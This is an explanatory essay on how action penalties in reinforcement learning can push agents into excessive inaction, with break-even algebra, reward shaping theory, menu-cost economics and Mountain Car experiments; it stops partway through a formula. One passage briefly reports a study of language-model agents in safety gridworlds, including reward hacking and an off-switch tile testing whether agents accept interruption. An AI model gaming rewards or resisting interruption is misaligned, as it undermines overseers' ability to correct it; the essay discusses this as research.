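# Action Penalties in Reinforcement Learning and Excessive Inaction

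## What does it mean to penalise an agent for acting?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers use this method to control robots, manage energy storage, play games and train language models that carry out tasks for people. In many of these settings, acting uses resources or risks damage. Motors draw current, phone calls take up other people's time, and a robot crossing a room may knock over a vase. Designers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score when the program acts, but the program can usually avoid the penalty entirely by doing nothing.

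Sometimes doing nothing is the right choice, though, so a motionless robot is not by itself evidence that anything went wrong. We need to define some terms before we can decide whether it does *too* little.

### A robot in a corridor

A delivery robot, the *agent*, stands at one end of a corridor, five paces from a parcel. At each step it observes the *state*, which here is its position, and picks an *action*: move one pace forward, move one pace back, or stay where it is. Staying is the *null action*, or "no-op", which represents doing nothing. Each action leads to the next state and yields a *reward*, which is a single number. Reaching the parcel earns 10 and ends the *episode*, which is one complete attempt. Every other step earns 0, and the episode ends after 20 steps if the robot hasn't reached the parcel.

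A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. "Always go forward" is a policy and so is "always stay". The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all rewards from the present onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. A robot that walks straight to the parcel collects its reward of 10 on the fifth step. With γ = 0.9, its return from the start is 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. With γ = 1, the return is 10. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

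The sums below use γ = 1, which simplifies the arithmetic and is harmless when episodes have a fixed limit. Without discounting, however, a robot that idles for fifteen steps before fetching the parcel gets the same reward of 10 as a robot that sets off at once. This is one reason designers started penalising each time step.

### Four kinds of penalty

Write r for the reward the task itself pays and r′ for what the agent receives once the designer has added a penalty.

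A **step cost** subtracts an amount c from the reward at every time step, whatever the agent does (r′ = r − c), to encourage the agent to finish sooner. For example, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, gives +50 for reaching a goal cell and −1 for every time step.

An **action cost** applies only when the agent acts: r′ = r − λ for any action except the null action, and r′ = r for the null action, where λ is the *penalty weight*. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, the usual form is r′ = r − λ‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the squared size of the action, so doubling the force quadruples the penalty. Designers use action costs to save energy or money and to discourage violent movement. In *Continuous-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, the reward for balancing a pendulum is a term between 0 and 1 that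 peaks when the pole stands upright at rest, minus a constant times ‖a‖².

A **rule penalty** applies only to specified forbidden actions: r′ = r − λ if the action breaks a rule in the current state, and r′ = r otherwise. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses one to train language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks. A rule checker inspects each action and the state that preceded it, and subtracts λ for a violation such as a destructive command or a call made before a required condition is met. The formula slightly simplifies the method, which attaches the penalty to the offending action and scales it separately from the reward for the final outcome. Rewarding success alone cannot teach these rules, because an agent that breaks them, for example by phoning people outside business hours, may well resolve more disputes.

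An **impact penalty** grows with how far the agent changes the world, or its own future options: r′ = r − λ·d(s, b), where s is the actual state, d is a measure of distance and b is the *baseline*, the state or course of events against which the designer measures change. It is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. Leike and colleagues point out that listing every implicit constraint, such as not harming the vase, the furniture or the people in the way, is laborious and brittle. In one of their gridworlds, a movable box blocks the way to the goal. The shorter route pushes the box where the agent can never retrieve it. The longer route leaves the box recoverable but earns less task reward.

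An agent that takes the null action normally avoids an action cost. It normally avoids a rule penalty too, since most rules forbid doing something, and it avoids an impact penalty if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Only a step cost applies whether or not the agent acts.

### Charging for time and charging for movement

In the corridor example, suppose the designer sets a step cost of 1. Walking to the parcel now returns 10 − 5 = 5, and standing still for the full 20 steps returns −20. At a step cost of 3, walking returns −5 and standing still returns −60. Both returns are negative, but walking is still better than waiting, as it is at any step cost.

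With an action cost of 1, walking also returns 5, but standing still returns 0 whatever the action cost. At a cost of 3, walking returns −5, so the optimal policy is to stand still. The break-even cost in this corridor is 2 per pace. An action cost therefore encourages passivity, unlike a step cost, which discourages it.

A step cost pushes the agent towards the goal only if reaching the goal ends the penalties. In a task that never ends, every policy incurs the same penalty c at every step, so the step cost doesn't change which policy is best. A step cost can also encourage the wrong behaviour if the agent can end the episode sooner without reaching the goal. If there is an open stairwell one step from the robot's starting point, then at a step cost of 3 the robot does better by falling down it (−3) than by fetching the parcel (−5).

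Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks, has one version of Mountain Car that penalises time and another that penalises action. In both, a weak car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on the right-hand hilltop. In *Mountain Car*, the car receives −1 at every time step, even when it selects "don't accelerate", so a car that idles through the 200-step episode ends with −200, the worst possible score. *Mountain Car Continuous* instead subtracts 0.1 times the square of the force and gives +100 for reaching the flag, so an idle car ends with 0.

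In the continuous version, using full force on all 999 permitted steps would incur a total penalty of 99.9, just under the reward of 100 for reaching the flag. Any drive that reaches the flag therefore earns a positive return, and without discounting, idling is never the best policy. But a learner that has not yet found the flag has only ever lost reward by using the engine. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous*, a variant for studying several objectives at once, keeps the penalties separate, with −1 per step for time and −‖a‖² for fuel, and does not fix their relative weight.

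Papers and tutorials use the names much more loosely, and "action penalty" can mean either a penalty per action or a penalty per step, partly for historical reasons. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993) analysed an agent that searches for a goal and receives −1 for each action it executes. The agent has no null action and moves at every step, so the two penalties are the same. Their later work, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describes the scheme as "penalizing the agent for action executions", and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) still calls it the "action-penalty representation".

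The paper finds that the charge makes agents explore more. It studies Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of the return for every action in every state, with all estimates starting at zero. When the agent tries an action and receives −1, that action's estimate drops below zero. Untried actions still have estimates of zero, so the agent tries them next and explores its world fairly systematically. If the only reward is +1 at the goal, every estimate stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance. The time to learn good behaviour can then grow exponentially with the number of states, whereas with the charge it grows only in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

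Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison in a corridor much like the robot's, 60 states long with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95. They computed the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, because a wider gap makes the right action easier to identify. The gap was about 0.0024 with a reward only at the goal and about 0.0485 with a penalty for each step, and the agents penalised at each step learned faster.

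None of this applies when the null action is exempt from the action penalty. The estimated value of every move the robot tries then drops below zero, while the estimate for staying put never does. A designer who reads that "action penalties speed up learning" and then penalises only movement may slow learning instead.

### Real costs and training aids

A penalty can represent something the designer cares about, or its only purpose can be to help the agent learn. Adding terms to a reward function to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) writes the shaped reward as R′ = R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the designer's addition, and warns that a careless F can change the task or even prevent the agent from finding the optimal policy.

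Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the corridor, Φ might be minus the number of paces still to go, so that at γ = 1 a pace forward earns a bonus of 1 and a pace back loses 1. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy and so cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows something further about the environment.

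An action penalty can change which policy is optimal, because the total penalty depends on the policy. A robot that stands still incurs no penalty and one that fetches the parcel incurs 5λ, so a large enough λ makes standing still the better policy. Most ad hoc penalties have the same weakness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions that a language model generates, notes that its own rewards may include penalties for stagnation and are therefore not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

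Whether that matters depends on what the penalty is for. Suppose λ stands for electricity the owner pays for. The cost is then part of the task, and the robot should stay at home when a trip isn't worth the power. The correct value of λ is the price of a pace, in the same units as the reward for the parcel. Suppose instead the designer added the penalty because early versions of the robot jerked about. λ then has no correct value, only values that happen to work, and a robot that stays at home has learned a different task from the one the designer intended. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the classical understanding that the auxiliary signal may speed up learning, while the original objective remains the standard for judging the result.

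The formula for an action penalty does not show what the penalty is for. MO-Gymnasium labels −‖a‖² as fuel, but a designer who only wanted smoother motion could use the same expression.

### Three reasons to stand still

With these distinctions, "excessive" can have a definite meaning. If the penalty is an action cost and the robot has settled on staying put, there are three possible explanations.

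*Justified inaction.* Each pace causes a real loss of 3 through power use and wear, and the designer has set λ = 3. Fetching a parcel worth 10 would cause a loss of 15, so the robot is right to stay where it is.

A mis-set reward can cause inaction. The designer has set λ = 3, but each pace reduces the trip's value to the owner by only 1, so the trip would still be worth 5. Staying put is optimal under the written reward, and the robot has learned to do this perfectly, so more training would not help.

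*Inaction from failed learning.* Each pace incurs a penalty of 1 and λ = 1, so under the reward as written, making the trip scores 5 more than doing nothing. But in its early attempts the robot wandered only a pace or two, so it was penalised and earned nothing. Its value estimates for moving fell below zero, and it settled on the null action before it ever reached the parcel at the end of the corridor.

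| | True cost per pace | Penalty per pace (λ) | True value of the trip | Return of the trip under the written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified inaction | 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Mis-set reward | 1 | 3 | +5 | −5 |
| Failed learning | 1 | 1 | +5 | +5 |

Inaction is excessive when the robot stays even though the trip has a positive true value. This means that either the reward is mis-set or the learning has failed. Li and Shi use the term *inaction trap* for a policy that avoids penalties by ceasing to act.

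All three robots stay still, incur no penalty and record a return of 0, so the designer cannot tell them apart from the training log. To identify the robot that is right to stay, the designer needs to measure success without the penalty, by counting the parcels delivered and subtracting what the deliveries really cost. To separate a mis-set reward from failed learning, the designer can steer the robot to the parcel by hand and add up the rewards it would have received under the written reward function. If the total is above zero, the robot missed a better behaviour that it could have learned.

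Researchers have built versions of this measure into their experiments. Sowerby and colleagues compare reward functions by counting the time steps on which the agent's preferred action matches the intended one. They don't compare total reward, because one function can give more reward than another throughout and still be less effective for learning the intended behaviour. Leike and colleagues give each gridworld a *performance function*, a second score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what the designer wants. They designed it so that an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. In the gridworld with the box, an agent that jams the box into a corner (a deduction of 10) and reaches the goal in ten steps would score 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. An agent that stood against a wall for all 100 steps would score −100.

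The visible and hidden scores can differ widely. One of the gridworlds has a tile that represents an off-switch. Half the time, it freezes the agent in place until the episode ends, and the agent keeps receiving the penalty for each step. The designers want the agent to accept being interrupted, so the performance function counts only the episodes without an interruption. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models in these environments, reports an average visible reward of −1.64 in this gridworld and an average hidden reward of 41.27. Much of the shortfall in visible reward came from step penalties imposed while the agents were frozen, so anyone who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the agents had mostly failed.

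A low harm score doesn't show that an agent succeeded at its task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) scores side effects in a grid of living cells by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed naturally. An agent that never disturbs a green cell gets a perfect score of zero, and so does an agent that never does anything. Li and Shi guard against this problem by reporting task success, rule violations and the number of productive actions separately, so that readers could tell if an agent broke no rules because it had stopped working.

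## When is doing nothing the best policy under a given penalty?

If a trained robot stays still, its designer should work out which policy maximises the reward as written before blaming the training. In simple tasks, this takes a few lines of algebra.

### The break-even action cost

Suppose a goal worth G lies n actions away and the action cost is λ. An agent that goes for the goal pays λ n times and collects G with the last action, so its return is

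γⁿ⁻¹G − λ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

An agent that never moves gets 0. The sum in brackets equals (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so the two policies tie when the action cost is

λ* = G · γⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ) / (1 − γⁿ).

Without discounting, the sum in brackets is just n and the break-even cost is G/n. For a goal worth 1 that takes ten actions, that is 0.1. With γ = 0.95 it falls to about 0.079, because the costs start at once and the reward comes at the end. The reward keeps only 63% of its value by the tenth action, while the ten penalties together still weigh as much as eight undiscounted ones. The gap widens quickly with distance:

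| Actions to a goal worth 1 | Break-even cost, γ = 1 | Break-even cost, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

A penalty tuned on short trips can make doing nothing the best policy on long ones. For example, at λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the agent should reach a goal ten actions away but ignore one fifty actions away.

Whether an agent should do nothing can depend on its distance from the goal. With λ = 0.15 and no discounting, an agent ten actions away would incur a total penalty of 1.5 for a reward of 1, so it should stay. From six actions away, the penalty is 0.9, so it should go. Tests that always start the agent near the goal would never reveal the states further away where it should stay. With any positive action penalty, doing nothing is also best if fewer steps remain than the trip needs.

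Uncertainty about success usually lowers the break-even penalty. If the goal is there only with probability p, and the agent finds out on arrival, the expected reward falls to pG but the total penalty stays the same. At p = ½, the ten-action trip breaks even at a penalty of 0.05 per action instead of 0.1. If the agent can find out earlier, for example through a window it passes after four actions, it can skip the other six when the goal isn't there. The expected return is then 0.5 − 4λ − ½ × 6λ, and the break-even penalty rises to about 0.071.

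Some risks have the same effect as discounting. Gao (2021) explains in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of not reaching the next state. Under this interpretation, the figure of 0.079 also applies to an undiscounted agent whose attempt has a 5% chance of ending after each action. A modest action penalty can therefore make doing nothing the best policy in a dangerous environment.

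### A step cost in the textbook grid

A step cost works quite differently. The standard illustration is in chapter 17, *Making Complex Decisions*, of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (third edition, 2010). An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a barrier in the second column of the middle row. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. The agent has no null action, rewards are not discounted, and every non-exit square gives the same reward R per step.

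The optimal policy depends on R:

| Reward per step, R | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Never leave: avoid both exits for ever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for +1 and take no risk at all of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Head for +1, mostly by the safer route, accepting a little risk |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of −1 |
| Below −1.6284 | Make for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |

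Other policies are optimal in the gaps between these ranges.

The extreme caution in the second row looks a lot like idleness. In the square to the left of the −1 exit, the agent repeatedly walks into the barrier, because it can then slip only up or down, and both are safe. Each attempt moves it with probability 0.2, so it spends five steps there on average. In the corner below the −1 exit, it pushes against the bottom wall and takes ten steps on average to leave. The agent accepts the delay because, at a penalty of 0.02 per step, ten steps subtract only 0.2 from its total reward, while a slip into the wrong exit would replace +1 with −1.

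As the step cost rises, the agent takes more risks to finish sooner. At R = −0.04, an agent in the third square of the bottom row still goes the long way round the barrier, which takes seven moves instead of three. At R = −0.1, it takes the short way past the −1 exit. Below −1.6284, an agent in the start square heads for the −1 exit because it is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. A deadline has a similar effect even at the same step cost. *Making Complex Decisions* points out that with only three steps left, an agent in that third square has to go straight up to have any chance of reaching the +1 exit.

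If the agent has a fifth action, staying put, and the designer penalises only moves, solving the grid again gives a break-even penalty of about 0.149 per move at the start square. (If the agent never slipped, it would be 1/5, or 0.2.) At a penalty of 0.2, an agent with a step cost hurries to the +1 exit and risks the −1, while an agent with an action cost never leaves the start square. One advantage of the action cost is that no penalty, however high, makes it worthwhile to walk into the −1 exit on purpose.

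The top row of the table shows that a reward can also produce an agent that never finishes, without any penalty. If the reward for each step is even slightly above zero, the agent can accumulate unlimited reward by staying in the grid, which is more than either exit gives.

### Additions that cannot change the best policy

On this grid, changing one number can change the best policy. Sowerby and colleagues varied the rewards for the whole grid, drawing a random value between −1 and 1 for each state. Of about ten million such reward functions, roughly 5,000, or one in 2,000, made the intended policy optimal. A designer who wants to add rewards for guidance therefore needs a safer method than trial and error.

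The theorem of Ng and colleagues supplies one: adding F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the discounted change in potential, leaves exactly the same policies optimal. The proof adds up the extra reward along an endless run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms of the sum cancel, as they do within a single episode, and γᵗΦ(sₜ) approaches zero as t grows, provided Φ is bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to extend the guarantee to policies that choose actions at random.

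A step cost has this form in a discounted task that never ends, because setting Φ to c/(1 − γ) in every state makes F equal to −c on every step. In a task with exits, however, Φ must be zero once the episode is over, so the formula also gives a charge of c/(1 − γ) for leaving, which is 0.8 when c = 0.04 and γ = 0.95. An ordinary step cost leaves out this exit charge, so it drives the agent towards an exit.

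An action penalty cannot be written as a potential-based shaping term, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), even in an endless task. If the null action leaves the agent in the same state, then F = γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s). The penalty for the null action is zero, so with γ below 1, Φ must be zero in every state where the agent can stay put. But then F is also zero for moves between those states, when it should be −λ. Without discounting, if the robot steps forward and then back to where it started, the changes in potential cancel, but the action penalties total 2λ.

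Some action penalties leave the best policy unchanged. In the corridor, fetching the parcel remains optimal for any penalty below the break-even of 2 per pace. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers all environments, but a much wider range of reward changes may preserve the best policy in a particular one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. For an action penalty, though, the designer still has to work out the break-even.

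The theorem also limits what progress bonuses can fix. Suppose the corridor robot is penalised 3 per pace, so that staying (0) beats fetching the parcel (−5), and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each pace towards the parcel. The corresponding potential Φ is −3 times the number of paces remaining, or −15 at the start. The trip now returns 10 − 15 + 15 = 10, but a robot that stands still receives 15 when the episode times out, because Φ jumps from −15 to zero. Staying still therefore wins by 5, as before. If the designer leaves out that final bonus, the robot does go, because the addition is no longer potential-based and in effect cancels the action penalty. Cancelling the penalty may well be the right decision, but lowering λ would be a more transparent way to do it.

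The bonus can still change the course of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amounts at every step, because the first gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) through its reward and the second gets the same quantity through the starting values of the two states. Their choices also match under the usual selection rules, which depend only on the differences between a state's estimates, because Φ(s) raises all of those estimates equally.

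A potential is therefore a first guess at each state's value. It can help an agent that has not yet found the goal, or hinder it if the guess is poor, but it cannot make a trip worthwhile if it wasn't already. Xiao and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for soft Q-learning, a variant that also rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. They warn that the equivalence may fail when a neural network stores the estimates, because gradient descent is sensitive to its starting point.

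### When the potential depends on the action

A potential that depends only on the state cannot express a view such as "in this state, prefer to move". Xiao and colleagues describe an extension that can, in which the potential depends on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the next action. This "look-ahead" form telescopes too, but the term left over is −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the agent does choose its first action. The shaped value of each action is its original value minus Φ(s, a), so the designer has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing actions.

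If the designer forgets to add the potentials back when the robot chooses an action, the robot may never set off. In the corridor with no action cost and γ = 0.9, setting off now is worth 6.56 and waiting one step first is worth 5.90. If the potential is 1 for moving and 0 for staying, the shaped values are 5.56 and 5.90, so the robot waits. On the next step it faces the same comparison and waits again. Adding the potentials back restores the original values, so the robot moves.

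Xiao and colleagues also describe a "look-back" form, which uses the previous action and needs a similar correction. Neither correction works as simply when the best policy is random. In that case, they feed the advice into an actor-critic method, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value.

Like this kind of advice, action costs directly affect the choice between moving and staying, but they are not added back at the end, and they shouldn't be if they represent real expenses.

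### Why a small fixed cost can justify long waits

So far the agent has had a single task. Many real agents have a continuing job, such as keeping a room warm or a camera pointed at a moving object, and must repeatedly decide whether an adjustment is worthwhile. Economists have studied this problem in detail because firms face it when they set prices. Changing a price has a fixed cost, called a *menu cost* after the restaurant that has to print new menus. Stokey's *The Economics of Inaction* describes the usual solution, in which the firm picks a lower threshold, an upper threshold and a return point between them. The firm does nothing while the price is between the thresholds, in the *inaction region*. When the price reaches either threshold, the firm pays the fixed cost and resets the price to the return point.

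The width of that region is surprising. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs*, treat a firm whose ideal price wanders at random, with variance σ² per unit of time. A gap of p between the actual and ideal price loses the firm Bp² per unit of time, and every change of price costs ψ. When ψ is small and the ideal price has no trend, the firm should act once the gap reaches

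p̄ = (6σ²ψ/B)^¼

in either direction, and then close it completely.

A rough calculation shows where the fourth root comes from. A random walk takes p̄²/σ² units of time on average to drift from zero to ±p̄, so the firm spends ψσ²/p̄² per unit of time on adjustments. Between adjustments the average squared gap is p̄²/6, so the firm also loses Bp̄²/6 per unit of time. A wider band reduces spending on adjustments but increases the loss from the gap, and their sum is smallest at the p̄ above. The average wait between actions, p̄²/σ², is then √(6ψ/(Bσ²)), so it grows with the square root of the fixed cost ψ.

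Suppose a camera tracks a target that drifts by about one degree in a minute. The camera loses one unit of reward per minute for each squared degree of error, and it incurs a penalty of ψ each time it starts its motor. At ψ = 1, the best policy is to do nothing until the target is about 1.6 degrees off centre, which means moving roughly every two and a half minutes. If the penalty is ten thousand times smaller, this threshold shrinks only tenfold, to 0.16 degrees. Small errors do very little harm when the loss is proportional to their square, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make them not worth correcting.

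Alvarez and colleagues credit the fourth-root result essentially to Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*. Hysteresis here means that a temporary disturbance has a permanent effect. If a shock pushes the state to a new position inside the inaction region and then passes, nobody moves it back. Dixit estimated that the effect of menu costs was two orders of magnitude larger than other economists' earlier assumptions had implied. Stokey notes that one or both thresholds may be infinite if the fixed cost is large compared with the worst harm a gap can do. The decision-maker may then be right never to act.

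All of this depends on the penalty having a jump at zero. Bertola (2009), in *Options, Inaction, and Uncertainty*, contrasts this with a penalty that rises smoothly from zero as the action gets stronger. In the smooth case, the best policy is to act all the time and vary the strength. The common penalty λ‖a‖² on motor forces is smooth, because a tiny force incurs almost no penalty. Suppose the corridor robot can take steps of any length, with a penalty of λ times the square of the length. If it spreads its five paces over the full 20 steps, a quarter of a pace at a time, the total penalty is only 1.25λ. The trip is then worthwhile up to λ = 8 instead of 2. A quadratic penalty tends to slow an agent before stopping it, so complete stillness is more suspicious under a mild quadratic penalty than under a fixed one. Friction or a steep hill can bring the jump back, though, if small forces achieve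 nothing.

### Waiting when acting would already pay

The break-even formula compares going now with never going. Often the agent could instead go later, and then it may be right to wait even though going now would yield a positive net reward.

In an exam question Bertola set for graduate students, a person walks past a wild mushroom on the way to work. The mushroom grows at rate g, and picking it takes a fixed effort K. Picking is worthwhile once the mushroom's size M exceeds K, but waiting longer is better because the mushroom keeps growing and the effort comes later. With a discount rate r greater than g, the value of picking at time t is e^(−rt)(M − K), which is greatest when M = rK/(r − g). At g = 0.02 and r = 0.05, the best size is 1.67K. A delivery robot whose parcels pile up at the far end of a corridor faces much the same choice, since one trip incurs the same penalty whether it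 brings back one parcel or three.

If someone else may pick the mushroom first, the person should pick it sooner. A risk of 0.05 per unit of time has the same effect as raising r to 0.10, which lowers the best size to 1.25K. Bertola uses the example to argue that more uncertainty does not always mean more inaction. For the camera, a target that wanders more widens the band but also shortens the average wait, because the target reaches the edge sooner.

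Price records are consistent with firms sensibly leaving prices alone for long periods. Stokey cites American data from 1988 to 2003 in which shops kept a price for about five months on average and then changed it by more than 8%. The size of the changes matters more here than the wait between them, because firms would make many small changes if changing a price were free. Large, infrequent changes therefore suggest a fixed cost. Firms also review prices without changing them. In surveys that Alvarez and colleagues collected, the median firm in the euro area reviewed its prices a little under three times a year and changed them about once.

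How long an agent stays idle is poor evidence of excessive inaction. A designer can learn more by pushing the state away from its target and watching how the agent responds. An agent with a sensible inaction region ignores small disturbances and corrects large ones. If it also ignores large disturbances whose harm outweighs the real drawbacks of acting, either the penalty is too high or the agent has failed to learn.

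## Why do learning agents stop acting even when acting would pay?

An agent can learn to do nothing even when acting is clearly the best policy under its reward function. It incurs a penalty from its first action but often receives the reward only after a whole sequence of correct actions. Most learning algorithms change a policy in small steps toward whatever has recently earned more reward. Early in training, acting slightly more often may only add penalties, even if acting all the time would earn a high reward.

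### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes n decisions in a row, and each time it either steps forward or stays. It earns a reward G only if it steps forward all n times, and each forward step incurs an action cost c. Let q be the probability that the policy steps forward at any one decision. The agent succeeds with probability qⁿ and takes nq forward steps on average, so its expected return is

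J(q) = G·qⁿ − c·n·q.

Gradient ascent, the basis of many reinforcement-learning algorithms, repeatedly moves q a little in the direction that raises J. The slope of J is

dJ/dq = n(G·qⁿ⁻¹ − c).

An extra forward step earns G only if the other n − 1 decisions also go forward, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. The agent pays c in any case. The slope is therefore negative, and the learner lowers q, whenever q is below

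q* = (c/G)^(1/(n−1)).

As q falls, success becomes rarer and the slope stays negative, so the learner continues all the way to q = 0. For ten decisions and a reward of 1, the boundary is surprisingly high:

| Action cost, c | Return from always stepping forward | Boundary, q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

A learner that starts at q = 0.5 with c = 0.01 succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so it gains about 0.001 in reward per attempt and loses 0.05 to penalties. Lowering q to 0.4 reduces the penalties by 0.01 and gives up almost no reward, so its return rises from −0.049 to −0.040. The return reaches 0 when the agent stops moving altogether. Always stepping forward would return 0.9, and the same algorithm would have found that policy if it had started at q = 0.7.

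A learner that starts at q = 0.5 improves only if the action cost c is below 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, which is a fiftieth of this task's break-even cost of 0.1. A cost of 0.01 would therefore keep the learner from improving, though a designer might think it was safe because it is well below break-even. With twenty decisions, the break-even cost halves to 0.05, while the largest cost that still allows learning falls to about 0.000002.

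Giving each decision its own probability doesn't remove the problem, because the boundary is the same if all the probabilities start equal. Real learners also have to estimate the slope from a sample of attempts, so their updates depend partly on luck. At q = 0.5, about nine in ten batches of 100 attempts contain no success. Most updates therefore reflect only penalties, even at c = 0.001, where the true slope is positive, and an unlucky learner can drift below the 0.46 boundary before its first success.

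A penalty of c on every step, whether the agent acts or stays, would not create this trap. The total penalty would be cn under any policy, so the slope would be nG·qⁿ⁻¹, which is never negative.

### Continuous Mountain Car

In Continuous Mountain Car, the best-known example of this trap, an underpowered car earns 100 for reaching the flag and loses 0.1a² at each step, where a is its acceleration. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016), in *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, included the penalty partly to test exploration, because it "generates a strong local optimum that corresponds to not moving".

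*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) calls the reward in Continuous Mountain Car *deceptive*. The car needs large accelerations to reach the flag, but until it gets there, it loses the least reward by not accelerating at all. Updates based on that early experience can therefore move the policy away from the solution. The car has to reach the flag early enough in training for the reward of 100 to overcome the tendency to stop.

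Colas and colleagues tested DDPG, an algorithm in which one neural network chooses the action and another estimates its value, with random noise added for exploration. They trained each version with 20 random seeds, for 500,000 steps per run. Most runs with noise on the car's acceleration never found the flag. In a separate experiment, they ran 1,000 trials of each method and recorded when the car first reached it:

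| Method | Trials that reached the flag | Average steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, noise added to the acceleration | 22% within 50,000 steps | – |
| DDPG, noise added to the network's parameters | 42% within 50,000 steps | – |
| Goal exploration, linear policy | All | 3,875 |
| Goal exploration, neural-network policy | All | 3,773 |

Goal exploration ignores the task's reward. It tries random policies, records where each one takes the car, and then varies them to produce new outcomes. The car reached the flag in the first phase, when the policies were still essentially random, so Colas and colleagues concluded that the task is simple for an algorithm that isn't misled by the reward.

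However, the comparison changes two things at once. Goal exploration ignores the penalties, but it also keeps the same random policy for a whole episode, which can produce the sustained pushes the car needs. Running DDPG without the penalty would have shown how much of the difference the penalty caused.

DDPG doesn't always fail on this task either. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud trained it successfully on the same reward two years earlier, averaging their results over ten runs. Their network for choosing the acceleration had five units in each hidden layer instead of 64, and they updated both networks after every step. The 22% success rate therefore reflects the training set-up as well as the reward.

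In 2019, Xiao and colleagues tested whether potential-based advice could rescue an actor-critic learner on the same task. Every run ended either at the flag or with the car motionless at the bottom of the valley. They trained each version with ten seeds:

| Addition to the reward | Runs that learned to reach the flag |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Potential based on the car's position | 20% |
| Look-ahead advice about actions | 40% |
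| Look-back advice about actions | 100% |

Ordinary potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it did little to help the learner find that policy. The potential was higher the closer the car was to the flag, so it penalized backing up the opposite hill to gain momentum. The difference between 10% and 20% is only one run. The result is weak evidence about shaping in general, since a potential based on the car's height and speed might have worked much better.

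The advice about actions assigned a higher potential to accelerating in the direction the car was already moving, which is nearly the solution itself. Its 100% success rate shows that a good hint can overcome the trap, but a designer who doesn't know the solution could not write that hint. Xiao and colleagues also give the penalty as a², ten times the usual size, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those for DDPG.

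### How effort penalties suppress exploration

Newer algorithms can fail in the same way as those in these experiments, and many have an additional weakness. The experiments themselves are now mainly of historical interest because researchers have since developed stronger algorithms. Soft actor-critic had already outperformed DDPG on the other benchmark that Colas and colleagues used.

These algorithms usually draw each action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The random spread is how the agent explores. Under a quadratic action cost λa², the expected penalty per step is

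λ(μ² + σ²).

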